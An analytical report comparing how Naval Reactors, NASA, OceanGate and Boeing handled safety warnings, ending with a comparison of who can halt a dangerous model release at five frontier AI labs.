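The order made Rickover's improvised double position permanent. The same director heads both the Navy's unit and the Department of Energy's. The two departments appoint the director with the President's approval. The director must have a technical background and experience in naval nuclear propulsion, and an officer in the post is to be nominated for the rank of full admiral. The director sets and enforces the safety standards for naval reactors and helps choose the people who operate them. The director also has direct access to both departments' secretaries, so a superior cannot easily keep a warning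 from reaching them.

The director's term is eight years, long enough to outlast most of the politicians and admirals who might apply pressure. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board called eight years the minimum, but under the order the Secretaries of Energy and the Navy can end the term early or extend it if they both agree. Admiral John Richardson left the post in 2015, after less than three years, to become head of the Navy. Requiring both secretaries to agree still makes it harder to dismiss an inconvenient director than if either could do so alone.

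A later president can normally revoke an executive order easily. Congress prevented this by putting the order's provisions into law. CounselStack, a legal database, records that Congress re-enacted them in December 2025, to remain in force "until changed by law".

The order omits much of what made the programme distinctive. It has no rule about seeking minority opinions and does not require technical managers to agree before a critical decision. These practices depend on training and habit, and a director could let them lapse without breaking the law. Tradition has preserved some of Rickover's methods. His successors have continued to interview officer candidates in person, a rite of entry that both Weber and Trice and Beyer would recognize. His early successors had also come up through the programme under him, so he had shaped them as officers even though he did not appoint them. The result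 is one of Weber's mixtures, in which law fixes the director's powers and custom largely governs daily work.

The order also kept the director responsible, as Rickover had been, for developing, building and maintaining the reactors as well as for their safety. This would worry a designer of safety checks, because Naval Reactors is a powerful check on the rest of the Navy but has no equally powerful internal check on its director.

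### NASA and the nuclear navy

The Columbia Accident Investigation Board compared NASA with Naval Reactors and with SUBSAFE, the anti-flooding programme the Navy created two months after losing the submarine USS Thresher in 1963. The board compared many practices, most importantly who could relax a safety requirement.

| | Nuclear navy | NASA's shuttle programme |
|---|---|---|
| Relaxing a requirement | SUBSAFE managers needed approval from the requirement's owner and from a separate body that verified compliance | Managers could waive requirements more easily |
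| Budget and schedule | SUBSAFE was relatively immune to budget pressure | The programme manager had to balance safety against cost and schedule |
| Disagreement | Naval Reactors encouraged minority opinions and bad news | Dissent had difficulty rising through the hierarchy, despite an anonymous reporting system |
| Past accidents | Both navy programmes taught them systematically | New engineers and future managers had no comparable training |

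Sullivan (2003) told Congress that his own post, in charge of ship design and engineering, was the authority for SUBSAFE's technical requirements (*Statement of Rear Admiral Paul E. Sullivan, U.S. Navy*). A manager who wanted to save time by skipping a test would have to persuade someone whose job did not depend on delivering the submarine. In the shuttle programme, by contrast, the same management controlled the engineering and the safety work, so the formally independent review before each flight was not independent in practice.

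Since 1996, Naval Reactors had taught more than 5,000 of its people about the loss of the space shuttle Challenger, while NASA had not used any of its own accidents to teach new engineers in this way.

The board concluded from these comparisons that an independent technical authority should set safety requirements and decide on any waiver, with as much say as the managers responsible for cost and schedule. It did not recommend finding another leader like Rickover. Its third example, the Aerospace Corporation, is a federally funded research centre with no comparable founder. The centre checks Air Force rockets from the design stage onwards and certifies in a formal letter that each is ready for launch. Launches it had verified failed 2.9% of the time, compared with 14.6% in the commercial sector. The gap probably reflects differences in the rockets and customers as well as the quality of the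 checking.

Like the researchers who studied high-reliability organizations, the board chose its examples for their good records. But the contrast in who could grant waivers is structural, so outsiders can verify it, and it is less likely to be distorted by hindsight than a judgment about culture is.

### How much was Rickover's doing?

When the board reported, the Navy had accumulated more than 5,500 reactor-years without a reactor accident. Rickover's admirers tend to credit his character for this record, but military discipline, a stable technology and the support of Congress are all plausible alternative explanations.

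Discipline cannot be the whole explanation. The Soviet navy also had ranks, orders and punishments, and it suffered serious reactor accidents, including those on K-19 in 1961 and K-431 in 1985. The loss of Thresher, with 129 people on board, is a closer comparison because the same shipyards and the same kind of crew had worked under strict rules for the reactor and looser ones for the seawater pipes. Naval Reactors controlled the standards for the reactor but not for the rest of the submarine. Navy investigators thought that a pipe in the engine room had probably failed, and that the reactor then shut down and left the crew without the power to surface.

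After the disaster, SUBSAFE brought strict verification to the hull and piping, borrowing partly from Naval Reactors. The Navy has since lost only one submarine, USS Scorpion in 1968, which lacked full SUBSAFE certification. Sinkings were always rare, so this is not proof, but it suggests that the rules made a difference of their own and that they worked on parts of the ship that Rickover did not run. Discipline probably explains why people followed the rules so consistently.

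Stable technology also helped. Naval Reactors had developed 27 plant designs by 2003, but nearly all were versions of the pressurized-water reactor, and the programme had long worked with the same three main contractors. Engineers could compare each new problem with thousands of reactor-years of experience, whereas the space shuttle fleet had spent only about three years in orbit. Rickover was partly responsible for this stability, since he tried a sodium-cooled reactor in the submarine USS Seawolf and then replaced it with a pressurized-water one. He set his demanding standards while building the first reactor of its kind, before the technology was mature, so maturity explains the length of the safe record better than it explains the standards.

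Congress's support may have been the hardest part to replace. Without it, the Navy would have retired Rickover as a captain in 1953, before Nautilus had sailed. Congress also paid for ships that did not have to earn a profit, and later protected the director's office by law. But its support also removed a restraint on Rickover, letting him stay in his post long enough to take charge of a submarine's trials at 81.

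Rickover's character seems to explain the system's origin more than what followed. Somebody had to demand expensive standards before any accident had made them popular, and be stubborn enough to defeat the admirals who objected. Admiral Frank Bowman became his third successor in 1996, according to the Naval Submarine League, and the long record without a reactor accident continued under all three successors.

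NASA could not simply copy the result. In *Statement of Admiral F. L. “Skip” Bowman, U.S. Navy*, Bowman (2003) stressed central authority, clear accountability and a conservative approach to safety, but did not tell NASA how to organize itself. A company could also face a conflict of interest. The director of Naval Reactors can both build reactors and judge their safety partly because nobody pays the director more for finishing first. A chief executive with both powers and a competitor close behind would often have a reason to judge safety leniently.

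## How do founder-ruled and rule-bound organizations shut out warnings?

Hyman Rickover both built naval reactors and judged their safety, and he was usually stricter than the people around him. Stockton Rush had similar powers at OceanGate, the American submersible company he co-founded, but used them very differently. In June 2023 he and four other people died when his vessel, the Titan, imploded while descending to the wreck of the Titanic. NASA had no founder in charge and put every flight through layers of formal review, but it lost the space shuttles Challenger in 1986 and Columbia in 2003. Before each of the three disasters, somebody had noticed the danger and told a superior. The cases differ in who had the power to stop the operation, and in what happened to the warning and the person who gave it.

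### Lochridge's report

A deep-diving submersible's pressure hull, the sealed chamber that protects its occupants from the water pressure, is normally a steel or titanium sphere. OceanGate used a carbon-fibre cylinder with a titanium ring glued to each end. No recognized standard covered such a hull, so only the company's own tests could show how many dives it would survive.

David Lochridge, OceanGate's director of marine operations, inspected the first hull and sent a report to Rush and the other directors in January 2018. According to the US National Transportation Safety Board's accident report, *Hull Failure and Implosion of Submersible Titan* (2025), he had found "very visible signs of delamination and porosity" in the ends trimmed from the cylinder, meaning that layers of carbon fibre were coming apart and there were small holes between them. Lochridge told investigators that he had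 taken design problems to the engineers many times before and that they had ignored him.

On 19 January, four days before OceanGate dismissed Lochridge, Rush met him and recorded the conversation. *OceanGate Titan*, an analysis by the safety consultancy Aerossurance that reproduces parts of the US Coast Guard's investigation, quotes some of it. Lochridge had repeatedly asked for documents on the hull's structural integrity. Rush replied that there had to be "some confidence in senior management", and that not everybody at Boeing got to sign off on the aerodynamics. He agreed that he had hired Lochridge for his careful approach to safety, but said Lochridge's idea of the right way was now "fundamentally opposite" to his own. He also said he would not force people to join his "religion".

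Weber expected a charismatic leader to treat an objector as someone failing in a duty, and Rush came close to this in his recorded remarks. He responded to Lochridge's question about glue and fibre by asking about allegiance. OGV Energy's *OceanGate Titan submersible* quotes the Coast Guard's finding that Rush and other senior officials met Lochridge's recommendations with "strong resistance and disdain".

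Lochridge's report concerned OceanGate's first hull, which the company found to be damaged in 2019 and replaced. The second hull imploded in 2023, and he did not predict that accident in any detail. But he had also objected to the way OceanGate worked, with too little testing and no outside check, and that had not changed much. The Transportation Safety Board of Canada's *Marine transportation safety investigation report M23A0169* describes how the company tested two one-third scale models before building the second hull. They failed at pressures equivalent to 3,000 and 3,300 metres, short of the Titanic's depth of about 3,800. OceanGate blamed defects peculiar to the small models, changed the manufacturing method and built a full-size hull without first testing a model made the new way. That hull passed four tests in a pressure chamber. According to the Canadian investigators, normal practice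 would have been hundreds or possibly thousands of test cycles.

### Warnings from outside

In March 2018, two months after Lochridge's dismissal, members of the Marine Technology Society, a professional body, warned Rush in a letter that OceanGate's approach could have "catastrophic" results. They contrasted it with the engineering discipline and safety standards of the rest of the industry. They wanted an independent organization to review and witness the prototype tests.

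The usual outside inspector of a vessel is a classification society, a private body that sets construction standards, inspects vessels for a fee and can withdraw its approval. OceanGate had been talking to one, DNV, since 2016. In February 2019 the company explained on its blog why its submersible, the Titan, was not classed. It conceded that classing helps ensure that builders meet accepted standards, but complained that approval of new designs could take years and called educating outsiders about each innovation "an anathema to rapid innovation". When the Bahamas told OceanGate later that year that the Titan would have to be classed to operate in Bahamian waters, the company let its application for registration lapse.

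The complaint about delay was partly reasonable, since nobody had written rules for carbon-fibre hulls. But an independent opinion is more useful when there is no standard. In April 2019 OceanGate did invite a surveyor from another classification society, Lloyd's Register, but only to watch a dive to 4,000 metres and certify that it had taken place. This would have proved that the hull survived one dive, but the open question was how many more it could survive.

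Being Rush's friend did not guarantee that he would listen either. Karl Stanley, a close friend who also worked in deep-sea exploration, dived in the Titan in the Bahamas that same April. Boat International's *OceanGate's Titan submersible at the bottom of the sea*, an account of the Coast Guard's public hearings, reports that Rush's side indirectly discouraged Stanley from raising a defect in the hull.

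After his dismissal, Lochridge took his warning to the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), the US workplace-safety regulator. He filed a complaint under a law that protects seafarers who report dangers, and told an investigator that the offcuts looked "like Swiss cheese". OceanGate sued him, alleging among other things that he had broken a non-disclosure agreement, and he dropped the complaint. OSHA typically informed the Coast Guard when it opened such a case, but officials at both agencies told the NTSB that they could not recall any contact about this one.

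The US Coast Guard's *Report of the Marine Board of Investigation* (2025) calls the lack of a timely OSHA investigation a missed opportunity, because early intervention might have led OceanGate to comply with the regulations or give up its Titanic plans. Lochridge made the same point under oath in September 2024, as The Journal's *A key employee says the Titan sub tragedy could have been prevented* reported.

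Canadian officials lost a warning in a similar way. In July 2021, an observer from the fisheries department joined one of the Titan's missions from St John's, Newfoundland. The observer reported that no regulator had approved the vessel, that few builders used its material for carrying people, and that OceanGate had no insurance. The fisheries department did not pass this on to Transport Canada, the marine safety regulator. Transport Canada had received scattered questions about OceanGate, but it concentrated on the Canadian support ship, whose papers were in order, and treated the submersible as the ship's cargo. VOCM's *TSB says Lack of Oversight Led to Titan Tragedy* (2026), a local news report on the Canadian findings, named this lack of oversight in its headline. Rush had rejected a warning inside his company, and officials who had no loyalty to him then let that warning and others like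 it get lost between offices.

### The rules OceanGate wrote for itself

OceanGate had plenty of written procedure. Its health and safety manual ran to 155 pages, although only four dealt specifically with diving. On paper, people also had the authority to stop operations. Anyone on a mission could call a "stopski", a five-minute pause to think about safety. A mission director monitored each dive and could cancel it, and was supposed to after three "strikes" (major problems or deviations).

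OceanGate's chief executive, Stockton Rush, overruled the mission director during a dive to the Titanic on 9 July 2021. The motors that released the Titan's ballast weights had malfunctioned, and the director repeatedly told the crew to jettison the whole weight tray and come up. Rush refused because OceanGate had no spare tray and losing this one might disrupt later expeditions. He proposed returning to the seabed and waiting up to 24 hours for the emergency links to corrode and release the weights. The crew eventually managed to drop the weights and keep the tray.

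In the passages that Aerossurance reproduces, the Coast Guard could not find any dive that OceanGate had cancelled because of accumulated strikes. Before each dive, the company also calculated a risk score from factors such as fatigue, experience and equipment condition. Former staff did not know how the calculation worked and left it to Rush. Such a score cannot reflect damage that nobody has looked for. The final dive scored 35, and only a score above 48 counted as a strike.

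No one ranked between the mission director and Rush, or above Rush. The manual called for a director of safety, but investigators could not identify who held the post, and several employees assumed it was Rush. The board included a retired Coast Guard admiral with no background in marine safety. Witnesses described its meetings as informational, with Rush presenting achievements and announcing plans. He was co-founder, chief executive, chief pilot and main investor, so he had a good deal of control as well as founder status.

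People who disagreed kept leaving OceanGate. An operations technician warned in 2017 that calling paying customers "mission specialists" would not change their legal status. He resigned after Rush, by the technician's account, told him he would buy a congressman if the Coast Guard became a problem. The director of finance and human resources left at the same time as Lochridge, also over safety. In 2021 OceanGate dismissed its director of engineering after disagreements with Rush. His successor's background was in software and electronics, so Rush and the chief operating officer agreed to handle mechanical engineering and materials themselves. When the successor left in early 2023, nobody formally replaced him.

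On 15 July 2022, people inside the Titan heard a loud bang as it surfaced, and gauges on the hull recorded a sudden jump in strain. OceanGate plotted the readings against time. The NTSB later plotted them against depth, a standard method, and saw that the hull had changed. Up to that dive, strain had risen linearly with depth. On the next three dives, the relationship was no longer linear in shallow water, a sign of internal damage. The NTSB concluded that OceanGate should have taken the Titan out of service immediately.

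OceanGate collected this evidence but did not understand it, so nobody had to suppress it. Most of the people who might have understood it had left. The Transportation Safety Board of Canada thinks that by 2023 the company probably lacked the expertise to see how dangerous its lack of expertise was. Dismissing a critic can therefore do damage long after the argument that led to the dismissal.

One person, a contractor who worked on tracking the submersible, did pursue the matter of the bang. She reported the passengers' worries, along with her own about the navigation system. A director told her she had a bad attitude and lacked an "explorer mindset", and said "we're cowboys and a lot of people can't handle that". OceanGate sent her home before her contract ended. At the hearings, the company's former director of administration testified that Rush had wanted a worker who raised safety concerns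 released for behaving "erratically, unprofessionally", according to Boat International. That explanation would be innocent if records from before the complaint supported it, but Rush's word alone counts for little because she had criticized his operation.

### Devotion, fear and money

The evidence that OceanGate's staff feared Rush is stronger than the evidence that they revered him. The US Coast Guard lists the firing of senior staff, and the threat of more firings, among the eight primary causes of the accident. If staff kept quiet because they feared dismissal, their silence is not evidence of Rush's charisma. The "explorer mindset" remark suggests that some of those who stayed also believed in the mission. So does the first engineering director's comment that Rush would not hire anyone who disagreed with him, although that director had refused to dive in the vessel he had designed.

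Staff on the last expedition told the NTSB that safety was a priority, that meetings about it were frequent and that Rush "preached" it. The biggest hazard they named was the small boats that shuttled people to and from the launch platform. Former employees, however, testified that the company ignored problems with the design. Both groups may have been right, because an employee could complain freely about the boats without questioning the founder's invention. The interviews with current staff also left out everyone who had already resigned or lost a job over safety.

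Lack of money may explain why OceanGate did not inspect the Titan's hull properly, but not why Rush dismissed Lochridge instead of keeping him and saying the company was short of funds. In 2017 and 2018 OceanGate at times could not pay wages, and Rush lent it money. In 2022 it could not afford to take the Titan home, and left it outdoors in St John's through a Newfoundland winter. A proper inspection would have meant taking the hull apart, and the company lacked the time and money. A less admired chief executive with as little money might have skipped the inspection too.

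The official investigations weigh these causes differently. In its probable cause, the NTSB cites inadequate engineering, with weak regulation and the misread data as contributing factors, and omits culture. The Canadian investigators blame concentrated power, groupthink and confirmation bias, and cite research on high-reliability organizations to show what OceanGate lacked. They add that concentrated power is normal in a small company and does not automatically harm safety. But it gives one person's view of risk an outsized influence, and the remedy is to bring in people who see the risks differently. Rush evidently believed in the hull, since he piloted the Titan himself and died in it, but sharing the danger did not make him listen to warnings.

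### Challenger

The space shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch on 28 January 1986, killing its crew of seven. Hot gas had escaped through a joint in one of its solid-fuel boosters. Cold weather had slowed the rubber seals, called O-rings, that were meant to close the joint. Engineers at NASA and at Morton Thiokol, the company that made the boosters, had known since 1981 that gas sometimes damaged the rings.

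In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), the sociologist Diane Vaughan concluded that managers had mostly followed the safety rules before the space shuttle disaster, and that following them was the problem. She had expected to find that they had broken the rules to keep to a schedule. She used the term "normalization of deviance" for the gradual acceptance of a known fault as normal because it has not yet caused disaster.

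Vaughan found the same sequence again and again. Engineers inspected a recovered booster and saw damage that the design did not allow for. They reported it, which officially raised the risk. They then analysed the damage and found reasons to think it tolerable, such as tests in which a ring still sealed after losing more material, or the second ring behind the first. A formal review accepted the risk and the next shuttle flew. When it came back safely, its damage became the new standard for what was normal. Nobody hid anything, and each step left a signed document.

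Waiving even the strongest procedural safeguard became a routine step before launch. In 1985, after gas had burned through a primary ring and damaged the backup behind it, managers placed a launch constraint on the seals, which formally barred flight until someone resolved the problem. They then waived it for six flights in a row. Waivers were a legitimate procedure, so an auditor checking for compliance would have found everything in order.

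On the evening of 27 January 1986, with a freezing night forecast, engineers at Thiokol, which made the space shuttle's booster rockets, tried to stop the launch of Challenger. In a telephone conference with NASA managers, Roger Boisjoly and Arnold Thompson argued against flying below 53°F (12°C), the temperature of the coldest launch so far, which had also shown the worst O-ring leakage. Their data were thin, since gas had also leaked past an O-ring on a warm day and they could not say at what temperature the seal would fail. One NASA manager asked whether they wanted him to wait until April. Thiokol's managers asked for a private discussion, in which a senior executive told the head of engineering to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. The company then recommended launch in writing.

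Several people on that call could have stopped the launch. Thiokol's managers needed only to stand by their first recommendation. The senior NASA officials who made the final decision never heard about the dispute, because the managers on the call thought they had settled it at the proper level. No safety officer was on the call because nobody had thought to invite one.

Vaughan's account is weakest on the burden of proof. A contractor normally had to show that a flight was safe. Boisjoly said afterwards that this time the engineers had to prove beyond doubt that the flight was unsafe, which looks more like abandoning a rule than obeying one. Vaughan answers that NASA's reviewers always attacked a contractor's reasoning, whether it supported launching or not, and that an argument based on a few flights and an engineer's unease fell short of the standard everyone there had learned to apply.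 Her reading explains why the engineers gave way, but it does not absolve the managers who heard a recommendation against launching and pressed for another.

The presidential commission that investigated the Challenger accident put more weight on schedule pressure and poor communication. NASA had planned for as many as 24 flights a year but flew nine in 1985. The commission also found that safety staff at two NASA centres reported to the organizations they were meant to check.

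Thiokol kept Boisjoly on after his warning but sidelined him once he told the commission about it. It also sidelined Allan McDonald, its senior representative at the launch site, who had refused to sign the launch recommendation. After Congress and the commission protested, the company restored McDonald, who went on to lead the redesign of the joint, but Boisjoly left. Rule-bound organizations can evidently punish critics too, though in this case the punishment came only after the critics had spoken to outsiders.

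### Columbia

NASA strengthened its safety organization after Challenger and then lost another shuttle, Columbia, in much the same way. On 16 January 2003 a piece of insulating foam broke off Columbia's fuel tank during launch and hit the left wing. Columbia orbited for 16 days with a hole in its heat shield and broke up on re-entry, killing all seven people on board.

Over the years, managers came to regard foam strikes as a maintenance problem, much as they had come to accept damage to the O-rings. The shuttle's design requirements did not allow debris to hit the vehicle, but foam came off on most flights, and technicians repaired the dents afterwards. Three months before Columbia's last flight, a large piece of foam struck a booster. It came from the same part of the tank as the piece that later hit Columbia, and after a review, NASA let the next shuttles fly.

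Analysts reviewing film of Columbia's launch discovered the foam strike on the mission's second day. They could not see how it had affected the wing, so a team of engineers formed to assess the damage. Military satellites and telescopes might have photographed it. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board traced three requests for such pictures, none of which succeeded.

The first of the three requests for pictures came from the analysts. The other two came from the team of engineers, one through a contractor's manager and one from Rodney Rocha, a NASA engineer who emailed his superiors to ask whether they could "beg" for outside help. None went through the channel that the mission's managers recognized. When Linda Ham, who chaired the mission management team, heard that people were asking for pictures, she tried to find out who had a formal requirement for them. She found nobody, and the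 effort to get the pictures ended.

The engineers needed pictures to find out how bad the damage was, but they could not establish a mandatory need for pictures without already knowing. They instead used a computer model designed for far smaller debris. They reported in their presentation that the analysis showed no threat to the flight, and people played down its uncertainties further each time they passed it up the hierarchy. AIChE's *Self evaluation tool*, a training document from the American chemical engineers' institute, notes that there was consequently no formal effort to confirm that the shuttle was intact.

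Rocha wrote another email, in which he called the refusal wrong and "bordering on irresponsible". He showed it to a colleague but never sent it, because he did not want to go over his superiors' heads. Nobody had threatened him, and he kept his job. He also could not be sure that pictures would save anyone. The board later thought that another shuttle, already in preparation, might have reached the crew in time, but only at considerable risk and if NASA had understood the damage within the first few days.

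Rocha had more power on paper than he used. *The Accident's Organizational Causes*, by the Columbia Accident Investigation Board, describes NASA briefings that said any employee could stop an operation at "the mere glimmer of a problem". The board concluded that this "did not reflect reality". Safety staff often accepted critical risks without evidence, even when they had the tools to assess them. The programmes they reviewed also funded them, and they said little at the meetings where managers dismissed the danger from the foam. The board's chairman, Hal Gehman, told Warwick of Flight International that the organizational cause was the loss of NASA's "system of checks and balances".

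Managers were again under schedule pressure. NASA had promised to finish the core of the International Space Station by February 2004, and managers received a screensaver that counted down to the date. Government Executive's *Investigators say NASA culture partly to blame for shuttle explosion* (2003) lists the rush to meet such self-imposed deadlines among the board's findings. If managers had classed the foam strike as a serious danger, they would have had to ground the next flights while engineers dealt with it. The shuttle programme's budget and workforce had also each fallen by 40% in the 1990s, John Logsdon, a member of the board, told PBS.

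### Expelling a warning and absorbing it

| | Titan | Challenger | Columbia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who saw the danger | Lochridge in 2018, others later | Thiokol's engineers | Film analysts and NASA engineers |
| Whom they told | Rush and his directors, then OSHA | Their own managers and NASA's booster managers | Managers, by three informal routes |
| Who could have acted | In practice, only Rush | Managers at Thiokol and NASA | The mission's managers |
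| What became of the warning | Rush rejected it, and OSHA did not pursue it | Thiokol withdrew it, and NASA's top officials never heard it | It lapsed for want of a formal requirement |
| What became of the person | Dismissed, then sued | Sidelined after testifying | Kept his job |

Rush asked Lochridge for confidence, while NASA's managers asked their engineers for proof. A demand for confidence is insulting, and someone who refuses it can tell that he is at odds with management. Conscientious people tend to accept a demand for proof because it sounds like good engineering, as Thiokol's engineers and Rocha largely did. This may be why Lochridge went to a regulator and Rocha never sent his email. When an organization expels its critics, they become witnesses, and outsiders can notice a run of departures. If it absorbs their warnings into its procedures instead, the critics stay and half believe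 that the system has dealt with the matter.

The two failures also call for different remedies. Protection against dismissal would have helped Lochridge but not Rocha, who was in no danger of losing his job. Rocha needed the right to order pictures without first proving that he needed them. That right would not have helped at OceanGate, where the mission director already had a stronger one and Rush overrode it.

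The contrast between founder-ruled and rule-bound organizations is not clean, because OceanGate also normalized faults. Rush had the Titan's front dome secured with four bolts instead of the 18 in the design because it took less time, and the company kept doing this until the bolts sheared and the dome fell off on deck in 2021. Aerossurance sees what Vaughan called the normalization of deviance in the way OceanGate treated noises from the hull. In this case, expelling critics seems to have come first and made normalization easier, because fewer people were left to object.

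Size may explain part of the difference. OceanGate had 15 employees at the start of its last season. In a company that small, the chief executive deals with every critic in person, and firing one specialist can remove all of the company's expertise in a field. NASA had thousands of engineers and had to follow civil-service rules to fire them. Lochridge might have had just as personal a quarrel with the managers of a 15-person bureaucracy, and a founder with thousands of staff might never have read his report.

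Two organizations chosen because they suffered disasters cannot show which kind shuts out warnings more often. The comparison leaves out founders who sacked a safety critic without an accident following, founders who listened, and launches that NASA postponed because an engineer was worried. Loss rates add little because, like injury counts, they measure harm rather than resistance to warnings. They are also imprecise here. The Titan's second hull reached the seabed at around 3,000 metres or deeper 15 times and failed on its next deep descent, a loss rate of about 6%. The shuttle fleet lost two of its first 113 flights, or about 2%. With so few losses, the usual 95% confidence intervals run from roughly 0.2% to 30% for the Titan and from 0.2% to 6% for the shuttle, so the true rates could be the same. The Titan calculation also assumes that every dive carried the same risk, although the hull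 was wearing out.

### Boeing's 737 MAX

NASA might have lost warnings in a way peculiar to government agencies. Boeing is a useful test of this because it was a company with rules and specialists but no founder in charge, as William Boeing had left in the 1930s. Rush had held it up to Lochridge as a model of trust in senior management. Two of its 737 MAX airliners crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. In both crashes, flight-control software called MCAS had pushed the nose down in response to data from a single faulty sensor.

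Some of what happened at Boeing closely resembles what happened at NASA. In 2015 an engineer asked whether MCAS was vulnerable to the failure of one sensor, and Boeing went ahead with a design that relied on one. In 2017 the company discovered that a cockpit alert, meant to tell pilots when two such sensors disagreed, did not work on most of the aircraft. After its normal review, the company decided that the fault did not affect safety and scheduled the correction for 2020. Some of the checkers also depended on Boeing, because its own employees did part of the certification work on behalf of the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US regulator. In an internal survey in 2016, 39% of respondents said they had experienced undue pressure.

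So the NASA pattern does occur in a company. But Boeing also admitted, in a 2021 settlement with the Justice Department, that two of its technical pilots had deceived the FAA about MCAS. Vaughan did not find such deception at NASA. Withholding information from a regulator is a plainer kind of resistance than losing a warning in a review. Boeing was competing with Airbus for orders and had promised airlines that their pilots would need little new training, so it had a commercial reason to keep the FAA from looking closely at MCAS.

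## Who can stop a dangerous release at each frontier AI lab?

Managers at two organizations could have stopped the Challenger launch the evening before, whereas at OceanGate only Stockton Rush could in practice stop a dive. Frontier AI labs, the companies that develop the most capable AI models, face a similar decision about whether to release a new model when it might help someone make a weapon or break into protected computers. Charters, share structures and safety frameworks (a lab's published rules on which dangers it tests for and what it does when it finds them) determine who may make that decision. At the five American labs below, the chief executive or people who answer to him make the initial decision. The labs differ mainly in whether anyone else can overrule it.

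| Lab | Who elects the directors | Who can dismiss the chief executive | Who decides on a release | Who can overrule that decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | The non-profit OpenAI Foundation elects all of them | The board, whose members the foundation can replace | Sam Altman or someone designated in his place | The foundation's Safety and Security Committee |
| Anthropic | The Long-Term Benefit Trust elects four of seven; shareholders elect three, and the founders hold 50.1% of those votes | The board | Management | The board |
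| Google DeepMind | Shareholders of its parent, Alphabet, where Google's two founders hold about half of the votes | Alphabet's board, for Sundar Pichai; Alphabet's management, for DeepMind's head, Demis Hassabis | Google executives, after internal review | Alphabet's management and board |
| Meta | Shareholders, with Mark Zuckerberg holding most of the votes | The board, but Zuckerberg can replace its members | Senior executives | Zuckerberg |
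| SpaceXAI | SpaceX's shareholders, with Elon Musk holding most of the votes | The board, but Musk can replace its members | Executives under Musk | Musk |

Directors appoint and dismiss a company's chief executive, so whoever elects the directors has indirect power over every release. That power is slow and blunt, because an elector who disagrees with a single decision can only threaten to replace the company's leaders.

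### Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI

*Public Good or Private Gain?* (Lévesque 2026) classes Alphabet as a traditional for-profit corporation. Larry Page and Sergey Brin gave up their executive posts there in 2019 but kept shares that carry ten votes apiece. In 2025 those shares still held just over half of the total votes, so the two founders could replace the board. Hassabis, who co-founded DeepMind and sold it to Google in 2014, is an Alphabet employee. DeepMind spent years asking for a more independent legal structure but had not got one by 2021. Under Google's safety framework, councils of Google employees review models that reach a warning threshold.

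Zuckerberg is Meta's founder, chairman and chief executive, and in 2025 he held about 61% of the shareholder votes. If the directors dismissed him, he could vote them out at the next election. Under Meta's 2025 safety framework, senior decision-makers inside the company judged a model's risk. Meta's Oversight Board, an outside body, hears appeals about posts on the company's platforms and has no say over AI models.

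SpaceXAI is the former xAI, which Musk founded in 2023 and SpaceX absorbed in February 2026. xAI began as a public benefit corporation, whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose against shareholders' interests, but it had dropped that status by 2024. Musk runs SpaceX and controls most of its votes. No one at Meta or SpaceXAI has stop authority.

Lévesque doubts that corporate structure matters much. She argues that Alphabet, OpenAI and Anthropic all profess to serve humanity, need enormous sums to train their models, and put financial interest first when it conflicts with their mission. If she is right, the unusual governance bodies at OpenAI and Anthropic make little difference. But OpenAI and Anthropic are worth examining because they are the only two of the five labs where someone outside management has a formal role in protecting the mission.

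### OpenAI's foundation and its safety committee

OpenAI began in 2015 as a non-profit and later added a commercial arm to raise money. In October 2025 it converted that arm into a public benefit corporation. The non-profit, now the OpenAI Foundation, owns 26% of the company but can appoint and remove every director. *Who Has the Power to Stop an AI Company?* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reports that a memorandum of understanding with California's attorney general confirms this power.

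Under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework for safety, an internal Safety Advisory Group assesses a model's risks and recommends safeguards. The chief executive, or a designated alternative, then decides whether the model is safe enough to release. Under the memorandum, the foundation's Safety and Security Committee also has power over releases. According to Stokel-Walker, it can require changes to safety procedures and halt a release, even if the model meets the company's own thresholds.

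No other lab in the table has stop authority this explicit. The clause about thresholds makes it valuable, because OpenAI writes the Preparedness Framework and can change it. If a revision made the thresholds easier to meet, the committee could still refuse a release. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reported that the company was revising the framework in August 2026, after its Astra model came close to the critical threshold for cyber capabilities.

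Nearly every director of the foundation also sits on the company's board, which weakens the foundation as a check on the company. To overrule the company, most of them would have to overrule a board they belong to. Ellen Aprill, a scholar of non-profit law, told Stokel-Walker that they would find it hard "not to be dazzled by the potential for profits". She still considers the settlement stronger than earlier proposals, under which the non-profit would mainly have handed out grants.

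OpenAI has partly separated the foundation's board from the company's board. Zico Kolter, who chairs the safety committee, sits only on the foundation's board. Paul Christiano, a leading AI safety researcher, joined the foundation's board in September 2026 and attends the company's board meetings as a non-voting observer. This separation does not make either man's seat secure, because the foundation's board chooses its own members and most of them also have duties to the company.

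Jesse Fried, a Harvard law professor, is more sceptical. *Anthropic is about to sell a safety mission Wall Street can veto* (Gioino, 2026) describes a paper by Fried and Idan Reiter on "mission guardians", people who can override investors for the sake of a company's purpose. Fried argues that Altman selected OpenAI's current board. He does not expect its members to do anything drastic soon, but he thinks a governance structure has to work for decades, under people nobody knows yet.

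Fried and Reiter know of only three for-profit companies that have had such guardians: OpenAI, Anthropic and the ice cream maker Ben & Jerry's. When Unilever bought Ben & Jerry's in 2000, it accepted independent directors who could override it to protect the brand's social mission and who chose their own successors. In 2021 the directors announced that Ben & Jerry's would not renew its Israeli licensee's contract. Unilever lost more than $20 billion in market value over the following months. The next year it did the opposite of what the directors wanted and gave the licensee permanent rights to sell the ice cream in Israel and the territories it controls. Unilever later spun off its ice cream business.

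The Ben & Jerry's dispute shows why legal authority to refuse is not enough on its own. Unilever could not easily remove the directors, so it found a way around them. The comparison is imperfect, since a committee might need to delay a dangerous model by only a few weeks. OpenAI could try something similar by asking the attorneys general who approved its restructuring to relax the terms. Fried thinks this is possible if the present structure gets in the way of a successful share offering. Those officials are the only people in the arrangement whom neither Altman nor OpenAI's directors can replace.

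### Anthropic's plan for life after its founders

Anthropic went public on 19 November 2026. Its prospectus describes two special shares that pay their holders nothing. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, which the company created in 2023, holds one and uses it to elect most of the board. A company owned by seven of the founders holds the other. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the founders' share carries 50.1% of the votes on general shareholder matters, including the election of directors whom the trust does not choose.

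The trust and the founders have power over different elections, so their powers can't be added together. The trust fills four of the seven seats. The founders can fill the other three if they agree with each other, because they hold 50.1% of the general vote and ordinary shareholders hold the remaining 49.9%.

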